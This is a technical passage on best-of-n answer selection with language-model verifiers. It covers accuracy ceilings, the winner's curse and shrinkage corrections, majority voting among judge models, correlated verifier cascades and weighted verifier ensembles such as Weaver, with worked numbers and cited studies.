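The selective verifier's AUC is barely better than chance, but its accuracy limit is far higher than the screening verifier's. Its accuracy as a pass/fail test is 82%, only slightly better than the 80% a verifier would get by rejecting everything. The screening verifier is the better choice for eight samples, and the selective one is better for 32.

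Pooling answers from different problems can also inflate AUC. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 across all patches but only 0.75 when comparing only patches to the same issue. The pooled figure rises when the verifier scores patches to easy issues above patches to hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between patches to the same issue.

To measure accuracy directly, the operator draws and scores as many samples for each pilot problem as the real system will use, then has a reliable grader mark only the highest-scoring one. With 64 samples on each of 100 problems, the grader marks 100 answers instead of 6,400. If 70 of the 100 are correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at 64 samples is roughly 61% to 79%.

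Marking a few more answers per problem also gives the accuracy for smaller batches. Out of 64 scored samples, the ten highest include the top-scoring answer from a random batch of 16 about 96% of the time. Marking those ten also shows whether the share of correct answers keeps rising with the score or drops at the very top. If it drops, it may work better to use a lower n or to choose at random among the answers that reach a pass mark.

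Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores is a poor substitute for these marks. When Iyengar forecast top-score accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from a small pilot, the forecast based on the observed upper tail was 5 points too high. The forecast that replaced that tail with a normal curve was 7 points too low.

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, comparing the verifier's confidence in each best-of-64 answer with how often such answers were correct. (A winning score tends to overstate the chance of being right, which is a separate problem from the ceiling.) Their verifier looks at all the candidates together before scoring each one, and it improved best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

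With that kind of verifier, an answer's score can change when the other candidates change. The formulas for $B_n$ assume it doesn't, so the pilot has to use the same batch size as the real system, and marks from batches of 64 can't be reused to estimate accuracy at 16.

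## Correcting for the winner's inflated score

Even if a verifier's scores are right on average, the highest of n scores is usually too high. The top answer usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the verifier happened to overrate it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The proof is short. Let $v_i$ be the true value of answer $i$ and $x_i$ its score, and suppose the scores are unbiased, so that for any given true values the errors $x_i - v_i$ average zero. Let $w$ be the answer with the highest score and $b$ the answer with the highest true value. Then

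$$x_w - v_w \;\ge\; x_w - v_b \;\ge\; x_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $v_b$ is at least $v_w$, and the second because $x_w$ is at least $x_b$. The choice of $b$ doesn't depend on the scores, so the last term averages zero. The winner's error $x_w - v_w$ therefore averages zero or more, and it averages exactly zero only if the best answer always gets the top score. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

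The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, because then only luck separates them. With independent normal errors, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for two equal options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. If three options differ in steps of one standard deviation, it falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 for that case. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and published a correction.)

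Errors that all the options share don't inflate the winner's score more than the others. If a judge model scores every answer to a problem too high by the same amount, the winner's score is too high by only that amount.

### Oil leases and single decisions

The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won almost every lease it bid for at one sale in the Gulf of Mexico and was then short of money for a couple of years. This account comes from AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, and is based on the recollections of Ed Capen, who worked on the company's bidding methods. Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained the problem in a 1971 article, where the term first appeared, according to the magazine. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one that overestimates it most tends to win. To correct for this, Capen's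 company bid about 30% of its own estimate, adjusted for competition and uncertainty.

Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom version, in which students bid for a jar of coins. The average bid is usually below the jar's value and the winning bid above it. Economists often hotly debated, however, whether professional bidders make the same mistake, according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research.

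The optimizer's curse affects even a decision-maker with no rivals, who estimates the values of many options, picks the highest estimate and is disappointed on average. In 1984, Harrison and March called this gap between expectation and result postdecision surprise. Many writers now use "winner's curse" for both this effect and the one in auctions, including Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. The remedies differ, though. A bidder has to allow for what the other bidders know, whereas a best-of-n system only has to correct its own estimate.

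### The best of 10 and the best of 100

Suppose the true values of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the verifier's score is the true value plus independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, half from differences in true value and half from noise. Among answers with the same score, the average true value is half that score.

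| Samples (n) | Average winning score | Winner's average true value | Overstatement | Best true value in the batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The average winning score for ten samples is $\sqrt{2}$, the standard deviation of the scores, times 1.54, the average maximum of ten standard normal draws. Half of that average reflects the winners' true quality, and the other half is error in their scores.

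The overstatement grows with n, but so does the true value of the chosen answer. Someone who takes the score of 3.55 at face value will be disappointed by the best of 100, yet it is still a better answer on average than the best of ten. An inflated winning score is therefore no reason by itself to draw fewer samples. (Accuracy can fall with more samples for a different reason, as it did with the erratic verifier in the previous section, whose highest scores mostly went to wrong answers.)

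### Accepted answers counted as solved

With a pass/fail verifier, the corresponding mistake is to count every accepted answer as a solved problem. In the running example, with $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the verifier accepts an answer within ten samples 95% of the time, but the submission is correct only 66% of the time. The difference is the chance of submitting a wrong answer:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{f(1-p)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

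The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy grows from 8 points with one sample to 29 with ten. As the number of samples increases further, the gap approaches the share of accepted answers that are wrong, about 31%. On a dashboard that shows only acceptances, the rate would climb toward 100% even for a poor verifier, as long as $s$ is above zero.

The proof above doesn't strictly cover this case, because verdicts scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection are unbiased only if every correct answer passes and every wrong one fails. The verifier's error rates cause this inflation even with a single sample.

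### Shrinking the score

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. In the normal case, the corrected estimate is

$$m_i = \mu + h\,(x_i - \mu), \qquad h = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The prior mean $\mu$ is the average true value before scoring, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the true values, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. The factor $h$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value. It is 1/2 in the example, so a winning score of 2.18 becomes a forecast of 1.09, which is correct on average. A noisier verifier has a smaller $h$, so the same score gives a forecast closer to the prior mean.

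This works because $m_i$ is the average true value of answers with that score. An unbiased score instead averages out to the true value among answers that share that true value, so the highest of several scores still tends to be too high. Picking the maximum doesn't bias $m_i$ as a forecast, because $m_i$ already takes into account everything that determined the choice.

For a pass/fail verifier on one problem, the same correction scores an accepted answer at the verifier's precision, 69.2%, instead of counting it as correct. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of ten samples is 95.1%, so the true accuracy is 69.2% × 95.1% = 65.8%.

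*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) raises the question of where the prior distribution comes from. For a verifier, it can come from a pilot set of marked answers, but it has to fit the individual problem. On the earlier benchmark, half the problems had a base rate of 0.38 and half had a base rate of 0.02. The precision across all accepted samples was again 69.2%. With up to ten samples per problem, the verifier accepts an answer on 85% of problems. Applying the 69.2% precision to every problem therefore predicts 59% accuracy, but the true figure is 48%.

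The forecast is too high because it treats late and early acceptances as equally reliable. On this benchmark, an answer that passes on the first draw is correct 69% of the time, one that passes on the fifth draw 44%, and one that passes on the tenth 22%. Using these probabilities removes the bias but requires an estimate of how difficulty varies, which a single average base rate can't provide.

### What shrinkage can and cannot change

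If all the answers have the same prior mean and equally noisy scores, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The system therefore submits the same answer, and neither its accuracy nor its accuracy ceiling changes. Bastani and colleagues similarly argue that statistical corrections for decision rules in general fix the evaluation but don't help anyone find a better rule if the chosen one is ineffective.

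A corrected forecast can still improve the decision about whether to submit an answer at all. A cost ratio of 4 requires an 80% chance that the answer is correct. The verifier's "pass" seems to meet that threshold, but the corrected figure of 69.2% doesn't.

Shrinkage can change which answer wins when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading by a judge model has noise with variance 4. One answer gets a single reading and scores 2.0. Another gets sixteen readings, with independent errors, and averages 1.2.

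| | One reading | Average of sixteen readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Shrinkage factor (h) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The raw scores favour the first answer, but the second is the better choice. Over many such pairs, choosing by raw score gives an average true value of 0.32, and choosing by corrected estimate gives 0.40. The same problem arises with software patches when some have run against far more tests than others. Different prior means can also change the order. In the earlier example, an answer accepted by the same verifier had a 69% chance of being correct if it came from one model and 32% if it came from a weaker one, so if both models have an accepted answer, the system should submit the stronger model's.

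Ben-Haim describes an alternative that doesn't need a prior. It sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its error scale without the true value falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the single reading above is 1.5 over the minimum and has an error scale of 2, a ratio of 0.75. The averaged score is 0.7 over the minimum and has an error scale of 0.5, a ratio of 1.4. This method also favours the second answer, but someone has to choose the minimum.

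### Systems that keep their own improvements

The curse becomes more serious when a system chooses repeatedly and builds on each choice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. They also scored instructions on 600 other questions not used in the selection, which gave a much better measure of the real gains.

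They assume that the true effects of the proposed changes are normal with standard deviation $s_v$, and that each measured effect has its own normal error with standard deviation $e$. For the best-measured of $K$ proposals, the gain is overstated on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s_v^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four proposals and 1.54 for ten. (The paper writes this with a shrinkage factor, but the two forms are equal.) Setting both standard deviations to 1 and $K$ to 10 gives 1.09, as in the table above. All the proposals also share an error, because the system compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. With newly drawn questions, that error averages zero.

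The formula covers the best proposal in every round, including rounds in which the system then rejects it. When most proposals are harmful, the bias is larger among accepted proposals alone. Suppose a single proposal lowers accuracy by $e$, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $e$. The measured gain is right on average, but the system accepts the proposal only when an error in its favor exceeds $e$. This happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages $1.53e$, so the system records an average gain of $0.53e$ for a change that lowers accuracy by $e$.

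Harmful proposals were in fact common. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current one, depending on the model and task. For 72 changes accepted in the first round, Hu and Tang compared the average overstatement with a prediction that took acceptance into account:

| Questions used for selection | Observed overstatement (points) | Predicted overstatement (points) |
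| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predictions match the observed figures only on average. With 16 questions, the prediction in one setting was 5.9 points and the observed figure was 1.9. In another, the prediction was 7.0 and the observed figure was 12.9. Those settings had only four to six accepted changes each.

The system reuses the same questions in every round, and the formula doesn't describe what happens after the first acceptance. If the current instruction won partly by luck on those questions, a new one has to beat an inflated score. Later changes were overstated by less than the formula for fresh questions predicts. Hu and Tang suggest that the inflated score may work as a hidden threshold, which they call lock-in, but they didn't isolate it as the cause.

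In a set of experiments with hypotheses fixed in advance, the final score on 16 selection questions was still 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the 600 separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a widely used tool that improves prompts automatically, also produced inflated scores. On a banking-query task with 16 validation questions, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

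Hu and Tang also tested whether shrinkage could improve decisions. If the average proposal has a true effect of $\mu$ and errors are independent, the best rule for a single round is to accept a measured gain only if it exceeds $-\mu e^2/s_v^2$. In one of their settings, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation ($s_v$) of 7.1. If the measurement noise ($e$) were 8 points, the threshold would be about 12 points. Over whole runs, a rule of this kind, adjusted for shared errors, ended 2.1 points below accepting any measured gain, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. The correction can change what the system accepts, but it showed no sign of a benefit in this test.

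### Checking the winner on fresh data

Fresh questions fix the average bias in the reported gain without any model of the noise. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 questions that had played no part in the selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the run itself had used, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. What remains is ordinary sampling noise, about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. (Their tests covered classification and school mathematics with models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for coding agents.)

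Scoring a single best-of-n answer again corrects its inflated score only if the new errors are independent of the old ones. In the normal example, a second independent score for the best of ten would average 1.09, the right value. But a verifier that always accepts a particular wrong answer will accept it again. If the second score is also used in the selection, it will be inflated too.

The winner's curse also affects anyone who tries several verifiers and reports the best result. Suppose ten systems are all 70% accurate, and each is tested on its own set of 100 problems. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best of the ten will appear to be about 77% accurate. An ordinary 95% interval around that score misses the true accuracy about 22% of the time. Testing all ten on the same problems usually reduces the inflation, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

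*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a way to calculate a valid interval for the winner from the original data. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and safe method, widens the interval as if all ten systems were serious contenders, from ±9.0 to ±12.9 points in this example. The paper's "zoom correction" widens it less when some systems are clearly behind, because those had little chance of winning by luck. If one system is far ahead, the result approaches the ordinary interval. The method works even if the systems' errors are dependent, as they can be when the systems are tested on the same problems, provided we can bound how large each error is likely to be. It is simpler to split the pilot in two and use one half to choose the system and the other to measure it, but then fewer problems decide which system wins.

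## Raising the ceiling with more checks and more judges

If a verifier accepts too many wrong answers, an operator can run it several times on each answer or add a different verifier. The combined procedure is also a verifier, with true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$. By the odds formula, extra checks raise the ceiling at a fixed base rate only if they lower $F/T$.

The effect depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Here, the running example uses three checks that make errors independently, each with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, on a problem with $p = 0.2$.

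| Rule | T | F | Ceiling | Average draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check only | 90% | 10% | 69.2% | 3.8 |
| At least one of three accepts | 99.9% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 2.4 |
| A majority of three accepts | 97.2% | 2.8% | 89.7% | 4.6 |
| All three accept | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The ceiling falls if an answer has to pass only one of the checks, because this rule raises $F$ by a larger factor than $T$. The other two rules look excellent only because the calculation assumes independent errors. A judge model that has accepted a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, and other judges may accept it for the same reason.

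### Majority votes

Iyengar gives each answer its own probability of acceptance per call. With many calls, a majority vote accepts almost every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects almost every answer whose probability is below it. Voting therefore makes the more likely verdict on each answer even more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If every call on an answer returns the same verdict, voting changes nothing.

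Write $T_k$ and $F_k$ for the two rates when a majority of $k$ calls decides. Compared with a single call, $k$ calls lower the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

so a rise in false acceptances does harm only if it is proportionally larger than the rise in true ones.

In Iyengar's example, $p = 0.4$. On each call, the judge has a 75% chance of accepting any answer in a group that makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting any of the other 40%. A single call therefore has $F_1 = 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.47$. With unlimited calls, every answer in the larger group passes and none in the smaller group does, so $F$ rises to 0.6. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the rest, so $T$ stays at 0.9. The ceiling falls from $0.36/(0.36+0.282) \approx 56.1\%$ to $0.36/(0.36+0.36) = 50.0\%$.

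A counterexample keeps the same wrong answers but has the judge accept each correct answer 60% of the time. $T$ then rises from 0.6 to 1, a factor of 1.67, while $F$ rises by a factor of 1.28. The ceiling goes up from 46.0% to 52.6% even though the judge panel now accepts more wrong answers. Those figures are for unlimited calls, and realistic numbers of calls give a less tidy picture:

| Judge calls per answer | Ceiling, first example | Ceiling, counterexample |
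| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| No limit | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The damage in the first example comes quickly, but nine calls bring almost none of the improvement in the counterexample. An acceptance probability of 60% is so close to one half that a majority vote needs dozens of calls to reliably give the right verdict.

### Eight judges on two benchmarks

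Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts released with *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Weaver. Eight language-model judges had assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 and GPQA. Iyengar simulated each call by picking one of the eight judges at random, then compared using one call per answer with using the majority verdict of nine calls.

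| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling, one call | 72% | 57% |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 72% | 64% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | –0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 at n = 4, +3.3 at n = 16, +4.8 at n = 64 |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A single call accepted 51% of wrong answers, and voting raised that to 53%. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but gains on the others cancelled the losses. On GPQA, nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. The gain in accuracy grew with the number of samples because false acceptances matter more in larger runs.

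Those gains also depend on not counting judge calls against the budget. When Iyengar counted a judge call the same as a new answer, nine calls per answer left room for only a fifth as many samples as one call did. Compared with the best allocation, always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always using one lost 0.1 and 2.6. So some repeated judging helped on GPQA, but using the maximum was not best at every budget.

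### Why pooled judge rates doubled the predicted gain

Iyengar first forecast the GPQA gain from acceptance rates pooled over all questions. The forecast was 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points at 4, 16 and 64 samples, which was about three times the actual gain at 4 samples and about twice the gain at 16 and 64. It was too high because the judges' leniency was linked to question difficulty. Their true-positive and false-positive rates had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with difficulty.

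An extreme case shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the questions are easy, with $p = 0.8$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.2$. The judges accept 80% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, regardless of whether the answers are correct. Their verdicts don't help the system choose which answer to submit, so the ceiling is the average base rate, 50%, however many calls the system makes.

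Voting over nine calls does not raise the ceiling here, but pooling the judges' rates across questions makes it appear to. Most correct answers belong to easy questions, where the judges are lenient, and most wrong answers belong to hard questions, where they are strict. As a result, the pooled true-positive rate is 70% and the pooled false-positive rate is 40% with one call, compared with 80% and 28% with nine. Putting those rates into the formula for each kind of question gives an average ceiling of 59% with one call and 67% with nine, an apparent gain of eight points.

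The real GPQA judges did have some information, so pooling only exaggerated the gain. The fix was to calculate the effect of voting on each pilot question from its own answers and verdicts, then average the results across questions. The predicted gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points, and the measured gains were 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8.

### Requiring every check to pass

A system can also require an answer to pass several checks in a row before submitting it. If the checks' errors are independent, then $T = t^k$ and $F = f^k$ for $k$ checks, so $F/T$ shrinks geometrically as $k$ grows. In the running example, two checks would raise the ceiling from 69% to 95%.

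Now suppose that 5% of wrong answers fool every check. For the false-positive rate of a single check to remain 10%, each check must accept the other wrong answers independently with probability $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%. Then

$$F_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^k, \qquad T_k = 0.9^k$$

| Checks, all must pass | T | F | Ceiling | Ceiling if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 69% | 69% |
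| 2 | 81% | 5.3% | 79% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 5.0% | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 5.0% | 64% | nearly 100% |

The second check removes almost half of the wrong answers that passed the first. Further checks can catch hardly any of the remaining wrong answers, so the third accepts 95% of them but only 90% of the correct answers that reach it. Starting with the third, each check makes an accepted answer less likely to be right.

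A majority vote is safer in this example. It gives a ceiling of 81% with three checks and 83% with nine, because it corrects most false rejections as well as the false acceptances outside the blind spot. Adding more checks with this blind spot cannot raise the ceiling above 83%, because even if they accepted every correct answer, the odds of a correct answer would rise by a factor of at most $1/0.05 = 20$, from 1:4 to 5:1.

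(Correlated errors on correct answers have the opposite effect. If every check rejects the same tenth of the correct answers, $T$ stays at 90% and the ceiling for all-must-pass checking approaches 82% instead of falling.)

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general theory of such chains of checks. Let $a$ be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer and $b$ the same for a particular correct answer, both varying from answer to answer. After $k$ checks,

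$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{E[b^k]}{E[a^k]}$$

where $E$ is an average over answers. Wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly those with a high $a$, so later checks face an increasingly difficult selection. Han shows that when no correct answer fails, each further check multiplies the odds by a smaller factor than the one before, unless $a$ is the same for every wrong answer.

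Correlated checks can accept far more wrong answers than independent checks would. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. After ten checks, the ratio is about 3,000.

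When checks also reject correct answers, accuracy can rise and then fall as checks are added, as in the 5% example. In a smoother example from Han, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then drops to 62% after twenty. If the checks erred independently, it would be 98% after five and nearly 100% after twenty. All these results come from calculations and simulated data, and Han had not yet applied the method to a real generator and verifier.

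Some evidence suggests that real judges share blind spots. Han cites a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine judge models from seven families supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Han also cites a study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

### What false rejections cost

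Han remarks that, in a system that generates a new answer after each rejection, rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". This is true only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, by the earlier ceiling formula, the precision of accepted answers, $tp/(tp+f(1-p))$, falls as $t$ falls.

In Han's example, one check that accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 69%. If it accepted every correct answer, its precision would be 77%. Han's formula above includes this effect through $E[b^k]$. The paper recommends that version mainly for systems that cannot generate a new answer, but it applies equally to systems that can.

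### Testing an extra check before adding it

The cascade formula implies that another check raises the ceiling on a problem if, among answers that have passed all the earlier checks, it accepts correct ones at a higher rate than wrong ones. Its average error rates on fresh answers don't show whether it will, since those rates are the same for the first and third checks in the 5% example.

An existing pilot can supply the data without new marking. In the example of 100 samples, the verifier accepted 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so a second check needs to run only on those 26. If the second check accepted 16 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, the estimated ceiling would rise from 69% to 80%. Eight wrong answers are far too few for a confident decision, but the same comparison, made problem by problem, works on a larger pilot.

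For repeated calls to one verifier, two verdicts on each of the generator's wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation. If the verifier accepts a share $m_1$ of them on a single call and a share $m_2$ on both calls, the correlation is

$$\frac{m_2-m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}$$

In the 5% example, $m_1$ is 0.10 and $m_2$ is 0.053, so the correlation is 0.47. The size of a permanent blind spot is much harder to measure. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings were 91% and 100% respectively, but their results were almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer and could be told apart only with fifty.

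### Weighting many weak verifiers

A majority vote gives a poor verifier the same influence as a good one. Weaver instead weights each verdict by how informative it is. An acceptance from verifier $i$ multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t_i/f_i$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-t_i)/(1-f_i)$. A verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by 9 when it accepts and by 0.11 when it rejects. For a verifier with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$, the factors are only 1.2 and 0.8, so its verdict can hardly ever outweigh the first verifier's.

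If the rates are right and the errors independent, ranking answers by these combined odds gives the lowest $F$ possible for any chosen $T$. In practice both conditions are doubtful. Weaver estimates the rates almost without marked answers, from how often each verifier accepts and how often each pair agrees. Under independence, two verifiers accept the same answer with probability

$$p\,t_1t_2 + (1-p)f_1f_2$$

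and with three or more verifiers there are enough such equations to solve for all the rates. The base rate comes from a small marked set, 1% of the questions.

Shared blind spots make verifiers look better than they are, because the method assumes that verifiers agree only because of whether an answer is correct. For example, several verifiers with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ on the problem with $p = 0.2$ might share a blind spot that makes them all accept 5% of wrong answers. From their agreement, the equations would give $t = 99.9\%$ and $f = 7.5\%$. An answer that two of them accept would seem 98% likely to be correct, but the real probability is 79%.

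Even so, the reported gains are large. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and scored them with 33 reward models and judges, none with more than 72 billion parameters. The table shows averages over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA) and two multiple-choice sets.

| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| First sample | 68.4% |
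| Equal weight for ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting on the final answer | 72.2% |
| One leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage of 100 samples | 91.9% |

Averaging ten reward models with equal weights was worse than using the highest-ranked one alone, so adding verifiers can lower accuracy if the system doesn't weight them. Extra verifiers also helped less as the group grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples. They report selection accuracy but not $t$ and $f$, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer false acceptances and how much from fewer false rejections.

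There are two reasons to be careful with the 87.7%. First, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights to questions grouped by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers. An operator without the answer key wouldn't know that ratio, so any figure that relies on such grouping is too optimistic. Second, the original paper gives Weaver 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, far above the roughly 43% that Iyengar got from its released scores. Iyengar used a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from the older Llama 3.1, but nobody seems to have explained the difference.

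Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation. A single model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined score, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper gives the saving in computation as 97.3% in one place and 99.97% in another.

### Checking with tools

A program that recalculates an answer is likely to make different mistakes from a language model that reads it. In one example from *T1*, a small model doubled 37, wrote 374 instead of 74, and got 383 for an equation whose solution is 83. The judge model approved every step, but a short program that solved the equation rejected the answer.

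*T1* has a small language model write four such programs per answer and keeps the answer if any of them accepts it. A second, model-based verifier then scores the remaining answers. Keeping an answer that only one program accepts raises $F$ as well as $T$, but it makes sense here because small models often write faulty programs that reject correct answers.

*T1* reports accuracy, precision and recall for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the verifier on MATH-500, and those three figures determine the error rates:

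| | t | f | t/f | Ceiling at p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge model alone | 77.6% | 17.9% | 4.3 | 52% |
| Judge model and program | 74.3% | 8.3% | 8.9 | 69% |

The program accepts about 96% of the correct answers that the judge accepts, but only 47% of the wrong ones, so it passes the test for an extra check comfortably. (These are pooled rates, so the ceilings are only a rough guide to any one problem.)

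To control for the extra computation, the experiment also tested a second stage of checking by the model alone. With 64 samples, accuracy was 45.4% with one stage of model checking, 46.0% with two, and 50.6% with the program. *T1* chose answers by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, not by first acceptance, but its results fit the pattern expected from correlated errors. The judge already averaged eight assessments of each answer, so another round from the same model added little.

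Writing the program also took fewer tokens, about 611 per answer compared with 4,431 for the judge's assessments. But accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest level of problems, where mistakes are less often calculation errors.

### Raising the base rate instead

In the odds formula, doubling the odds that a sample is correct raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling $t/f$. In the running example, a better generator with $p = 0.4$ would raise the odds by a factor of 2.7 and the ceiling from 69% to 86%. Reaching the same ceiling with the old generator would require cutting $f$ from 10% to 3.75%.

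A better generator also needs fewer samples and does better on the first attempt. But its mistakes may be more convincing, as the measurements on stronger models showed. If $f$ rose from 10% to 25% along with the base rate, the ceiling would be 71%, and almost all of the gain would disappear.

Improving the generator matters most when the verifier is weak. Suppose some method raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.55, and the verifier accepts every correct answer:

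| False-positive rate (f) | Ceiling at p = 0.2 | Ceiling at p = 0.55 | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 55% | 35 |
| 25% | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 5% | 83% | 96% | 13 |

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on difficult competitive programming problems. For each target problem, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model invents related practice problems with tests, and another copy trains on them before attempting the target. The training never uses a verifier for the target problem itself.

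They then filtered eight answers per problem through verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong answers, and through real test suites, and measured the share of the remaining answers that were correct. The method beat rejection sampling, majority voting and prompt optimization at every verifier strength, and its lead grew as the verifier got weaker. With no verifier, it raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points. However, it requires a separate training run for every problem, which is far more work than another call to a judge. It also did not help on problems where the original model almost never finds the answer, which are the ones that need the lowest false-positive rates.
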